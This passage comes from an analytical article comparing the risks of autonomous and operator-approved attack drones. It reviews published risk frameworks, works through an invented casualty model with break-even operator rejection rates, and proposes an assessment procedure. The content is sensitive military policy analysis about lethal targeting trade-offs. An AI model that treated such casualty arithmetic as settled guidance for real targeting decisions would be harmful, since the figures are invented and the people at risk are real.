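The bands are too wide for comparing weapons, as are those in Military Standard 882E. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 flights shares the first column with one that fails once in six. The matrix also doesn't specify a period. The first weapon has a 0.1% chance of failing on its next flight but a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000. If a failure would be serious, the weapon's risk is negligible over one flight and extreme over 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such matrices have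 well-known faults, and they mention continuous scales as an alternative.

Assessors grade the knowledge behind each estimate as weak, medium or strong, and can treat a weakly supported estimate as if it were higher. A 10% chance of attacking the wrong target, based on a few simulations, might therefore rank as high as a well-documented 30% chance of a successful hack. This is useful because it would make it harder for a manager to win approval with a reassuring guess.

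The last stage is to decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy that compares the damage to a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, with the benefit of using the weapon:

priority of the principle = (damage to the principle × its general importance) ÷ (benefit of the weapon × the general importance of that benefit)

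A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon. The weapon could be broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions or unacceptable. Blanchard and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, because people could see them as arbitrary. They want an international forum to settle the thresholds, but admit that it is hard to define the community whose tolerance counts. A commander can't wait for the forum, and could use the formula only as a reminder to weigh harm against benefit.

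### Counting the risk of not using a weapon

When a commander considers deploying a weapon, the US military already assesses what would happen without it, Jack Shanahan writes in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, a 2024 article on the law blog Opinio Juris. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of both Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He describes two assessments. "Risk to mission" covers how much the weapon would help the mission succeed, how much the mission would be compromised without it, and what the weapon would cost. "Risk to force" covers whether using the weapon, or not using it, makes harm to American and allied personnel more likely.

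This makes the assessment include the downsides of caution, as supporters of autonomy think it should. But neither heading, risk to mission or risk to force, covers civilians. Shanahan deals with them separately, through legal reviews and the general aim of limiting civilian casualties. If an autonomous drone's mistakes killed foreign civilians, while the targets a semi-autonomous drone missed went on to kill the army's own soldiers, an assessment of these two risks alone would favor the autonomous drone however many civilians it killed. Adding risk to civilians as a third heading would correct this.

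Shanahan also sorts military AI into five levels, based on a model by R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general:

1. Weapons with excessive risk, which most states would agree not to use. The standard example is AI that replaces human judgment in a nuclear launch. Lethal weapons that go on learning in use, with no possibility of human intervention, might also belong here.
2. High-risk weapons, which a military may use with stringent safeguards.
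3. Medium-risk weapons, which normally include all purely defensive ones.
4. Critical decision support, such as a model that plans attacks.
5. Non-critical decision support, such as personnel software.

Assessors choose a level by considering how autonomous and lethal a weapon is, whether its effects are reversible, whether it is mainly for attack or defence, and whether it works alone, through a network or in a swarm. They also consider urgency and the consequences of going without the weapon.

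The risk levels help a ministry decide which projects need the most scrutiny, but they are too coarse for choosing between two versions of a weapon. A drone that hunts rocket launchers could be high-risk with or without human approval. A defensive gun would normally be medium-risk whether it guards a ship in an empty sea or a base beside a civilian airport.

Shanahan suggests that the military might tolerate more risk in decision support than in weapons, but this is questionable when the software suggests targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that software that only analyses intelligence can make the same mistakes as software that nominates targets, and that these mistakes can be equally severe. If Maven did recommend the school in Minab as a target, a system at Shanahan's fourth level contributed to more than 100 deaths.

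### A checklist of 565 questions

CNA's researchers started from other people's worries. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, papers by campaigners against autonomous weapons, and studies of self-driving cars and facial recognition. After removing duplicates and anything that autonomy didn't affect, they had 565 questions under 13 headings. Among them are:

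- Could a non-autonomous system carry out the operation?
- Does the machine's speed justify the risk of an error that a person would be unlikely to make?
- Can commanders reduce a weapon's autonomy if it carries more ammunition?
- If the weapon loses its link, can it wait, return to base or destroy itself, and will it hold its fire against targets that nobody has chosen?
- Will the mission last so long, or cover so wide an area, that the assumptions behind the plan stop being true?

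An unsatisfactory answer reveals a risk that someone has to reduce or accept. Programme managers can turn the questions into contract requirements. For example, "Can it recognise a Red Cross symbol?" becomes "It shall recognise a Red Cross symbol." If the money runs out before engineers have dealt with a risk, the risk passes to the commanders who receive the weapon. They can use the same questions before a mission.

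Stumborg and colleagues didn't rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the mission. They also didn't want to rely on how often a concern appeared in their documents. For example, only two documents mentioned recognising an enemy's surrender, though this matters in many situations.

However, the list can't produce an overall answer. Two versions of a weapon might each do badly on 20 questions, and the method wouldn't show which was more dangerous. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in performance. A drone that recognises a Red Cross symbol 99% of the time in sunshine and 60% of the time in rain could get a "yes". Stumborg and colleagues accept that nobody can deal with all 565 questions for every mission, so staff have to select some, and a hurried team may leave out the awkward ones.

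However, the report comes closer than the other three methods to requiring a direct comparison. Under "necessity of autonomy", it asks whether the weapon has enough military advantage over a non-autonomous alternative to justify the additional risk, and it counts fewer civilian casualties as a possible advantage. It suggests that the user may prefer the non-autonomous weapon if the two perform about equally, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether they do.

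### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The following figures are invented. An army has 25 identical drones that search for mobile rocket launchers. It can let them attack by themselves or make them wait for an operator's approval.

In a month, the drones come across friendly or civilian vehicles 1,000 times and mistake 1 in 1,000 for a launcher. Without an operator, they make an average of one wrong attack a month. An operator who rejects 80% of wrong proposals cuts the average to 0.2, and one who rejects only 20% cuts it to 0.8. Each wrong attack kills four people.

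The drones also find 20 real launchers a month. Jamming cuts the link to the operator in two of those cases, so drones that need approval can't attack. Each launcher that escapes goes on to kill one person on average.

| | Deaths from wrong attacks | Deaths from lost engagements | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Semi-autonomous, operator rejects 80% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
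| Semi-autonomous, operator rejects 20% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The semi-autonomous drones are safer with the good operator and more dangerous with the poor one, although they make fewer wrong attacks in both cases.

The break-even point is where the deaths that approval prevents equal the deaths that it causes:

exposures × error rate × rejection rate × deaths per wrong attack = engagements lost × deaths per lost engagement

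Solving this for the rejection rate gives the share of wrong proposals that the operator has to catch:

break-even rejection rate = (engagements lost × deaths per lost engagement) ÷ (exposures × error rate × deaths per wrong attack)

In this example, requiring approval does more good than harm only if crews reject more than (2 × 1) ÷ (1,000 × 1/1,000 × 4), or 50%, of false targets. The army should require approval if exercises with planted false targets show that crews exceed that rate.

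The same equation gives the amount of jamming the army can tolerate. With the good operator, approval prevents 3.2 deaths, so requiring it is worthwhile until jamming blocks more than 3.2 engagements a month, or 16% of the 20 launchers. With the poor operator, the limit is 0.8 engagements, or 4%.

Operators also refuse some real targets. If the good operator wrongly refuses 5% of the 18 launchers that jamming doesn't affect, another 0.9 escape, and the total rises from 2.8 deaths to 3.7. At 10%, the total is 4.6, and the autonomous drones become the safer choice.

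(Jamming blocks some wrong proposals too, which the table ignores. If it blocked a tenth of them, the break-even rejection rate would fall from 50% to about 44%.)

### Which input decides the answer

Changing one figure at a time shows which of them the army most needs to know:

| Change | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, 80% rejected | Semi-autonomous, 20% rejected | Break-even rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
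| None | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 100 exposures instead of 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | Over 100% |
| 10,000 exposures | 40 | 10 | 34 | 5% |
| Jamming blocks half of the engagements | 4.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | Over 100% |
| An escaped launcher kills 0.2 people on average | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 10% |

The operator's skill determines which weapon is better only in the first row. With 100 exposures, even a perfect operator could prevent just 0.4 deaths, fewer than the two that result from jamming. With 10,000, even a poor operator would prevent well over two. The army should therefore calculate the break-even rate before it spends months measuring its crews' skill. If the rate is above 100%, even a perfect operator couldn't prevent as many deaths as jamming causes on these averages, and if it is close to zero, almost any operator would prevent enough deaths to justify requiring approval.

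A change in the error rate has the same effect as a change in exposure. If the drones mistake 1 vehicle in 100 for a launcher, instead of 1 in 1,000, the autonomous version kills 40 people a month. Testers can't rule out the higher error rate after 300 trials without a mistake.

Shorter flights might not change which version is better. If the army halves the flying time, the drones will meet about half as many civilian vehicles and half as many launchers. Fewer people will die by mistake, but the break-even rate will stay at 50%. To change which version is better, the army has to change the ratio of civilian vehicles to launchers, for instance by closing roads to civilians or searching only where launchers are likely to be.

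The harm from an escaped launcher is probably the least certain figure. Crews can count vehicles and instructors can plant false targets, but nobody sees what a destroyed launcher would have done. An office that wants autonomous drones could justify them by assuming that every escaped launcher kills five people. Requiring analysts to base the figure on what escaped launchers did in previous months would make this harder.

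The comparison also depends on whose deaths are counted. The totals treat everyone equally. If wrong attacks killed only foreign civilians and escaped launchers killed only the army's own soldiers, counting only the army's losses would give zero deaths for the autonomous drones and two for the semi-autonomous ones.

### A third option

The army could also build drones that need an operator's approval to attack while the link works but attack without it when the link fails. In the original example, where a tenth of exposures occur under jamming, these drones would lose no engagements to jamming. With the good operator, they would make 0.28 wrong attacks a month and kill about 1.1 people by mistake, far fewer than the total for either of the other versions. Even with the poor operator, they would kill about 3.3.

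This is the "fail-deadly" rule that Scharre described. It looks like the best choice on these averages, but they don't account for the enemy's control over the jamming. An opponent who wanted to embarrass the army could jam the link as a column of refugees passed. If jamming covered the whole front, all 25 drones would act alone at once and nobody could call them back.

### Adding a fault across the fleet

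Suppose each of the 25 drones carries four missiles, and a shared fault makes all the drones attack wrong targets until they run out of missiles. At four deaths per attack, the 100 wrong attacks kill 400 people. If the drones need approval and the operators discover the problem after ten wrong attacks, 40 people die.

If the chance of such a fault is 1% a month, it adds an average of four deaths to the autonomous total, raising it to 8.0. It adds only 0.4 to the semi-autonomous totals, raising them to 3.2 and 5.6. Approval is then the better choice even with the poor operator, as it is whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 300 a month.

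This result depends on somebody learning of the mistakes. If the poor operators never found out and went on rejecting 20% of the wrong proposals, they would prevent only 20 of the 100 wrong attacks. The monthly chance of a fault would then have to exceed about 1 in 67 before approval was worthwhile.

No army could show by experience alone that the chance of a fault was below 1 in 300 a month, since that would take about 900 months, or 75 years, without one. Basing the whole decision on that figure would therefore make little sense. The army can instead ask whether it could accept 400 deaths in one day, and put fewer drones and missiles in the air if it couldn't.

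### A procedure for the comparison

No published method covers the whole task, but the methods and the worked example together suggest an order for the steps. According to DoD's *System Safety Engineering*, a working group that the Pentagon chartered in September 2021 is updating Military Standard 882E. The new version would be an obvious place to require steps like the following.

1. **Define the mission and the alternative.** The question of whether a non-autonomous system could do the job comes from Stumborg and colleagues. It is an inference that the alternative should be the best available one. A semi-autonomous drone with a jam-resistant radio and a controller nearby is a fair rival, but one with a cheap radio and a distant controller isn't. Assessors should also include a supervised version and any version that changes its behaviour when it loses its link.

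2. **Put an upper limit on exposure.** Blanchard and colleagues ask what is within the weapon's reach, and Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the length and area of the mission could invalidate the plan. Turning this into a number is an inference. Analysts could count vehicles in drone footage from several days, including a market day, and use the busiest.

3. **Estimate ranges instead of single figures.** Grading the knowledge behind each estimate comes from Blanchard and colleagues. Calculating the break-even rate at both ends of the range is inferred. Suppose the drones' error rate is somewhere between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300, and jamming costs between one and four engagements a month. The break-even rejection rate could then be anything from 7.5% to an impossible 300%. An army with estimates this vague doesn't know which version is safer, and would do better to run more trials than to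 argue about the average. If it has to decide at once, it could follow CNA's suggestion for weapons that perform about equally and choose the one that isn't autonomous.

4. **Examine the worst case separately.** This comes from Scharre. Assessors should write down the largest number of wrong attacks that one shared fault could cause, without multiplying it by a probability that nobody can measure.

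5. **Choose limits.** Boulanin and colleagues provide the main ones, on targets, area, duration and surroundings, and Stumborg and colleagues add the idea of reducing autonomy as ammunition increases. It is an inference that assessors should then repeat the comparison with the same limits on both versions. Otherwise they might credit human approval with a benefit that comes from carrying fewer missiles.

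6. **Name the person who accepts the risk.** Shanahan says that risk evaluations should help commanders understand who may accept which risks. American safety rules already require a signature. What that person should see is inferred: the ranges, the break-even rate, the worst case, and the expected deaths among civilians and among the army's own forces as separate figures. Since unresolved risks pass to the commanders who use the weapon, they need the same document.

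7. **Set conditions for suspending use.** This step is inferred, mainly from the Patriot accidents of 2003, after which commanders had to improvise. An army that expects one wrong attack a month could decide beforehand to stop if it sees four. That would happen by bad luck in only about one month in 50. If the true average were five a month, the rule would stop the drones in the first month nearly three times out of four. The army should also stop at once if two drones make the same unexplained mistake, because they may share a fault. Neither rule works unless someone checks what the drones hit.

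8. **Record near misses.** Stumborg and colleagues want logs of what a weapon's sensors detected, what it did and what happened, though they concede that this may be impossible for disposable drones. A drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit its data first. It is an inference that semi-autonomous weapons are the best source of near misses. With an operator who rejects 80% of wrong proposals, the army would see four near misses for every wrong attack, and could correct its estimate of the error rate without waiting for more people to die.

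9. **Reassess after each software change.** This is stricter than the American directive, and it is inferred from the way small updates add up. Most reassessments could be short. If engineers have changed only the battery display, they need to show that target recognition works as before. If they have retrained the recognition software, the old trials no longer count towards its error rate, and the army has to go back to the third step. It also has to repeat the second step whenever the drones move to a new area, even if nobody has touched the software.
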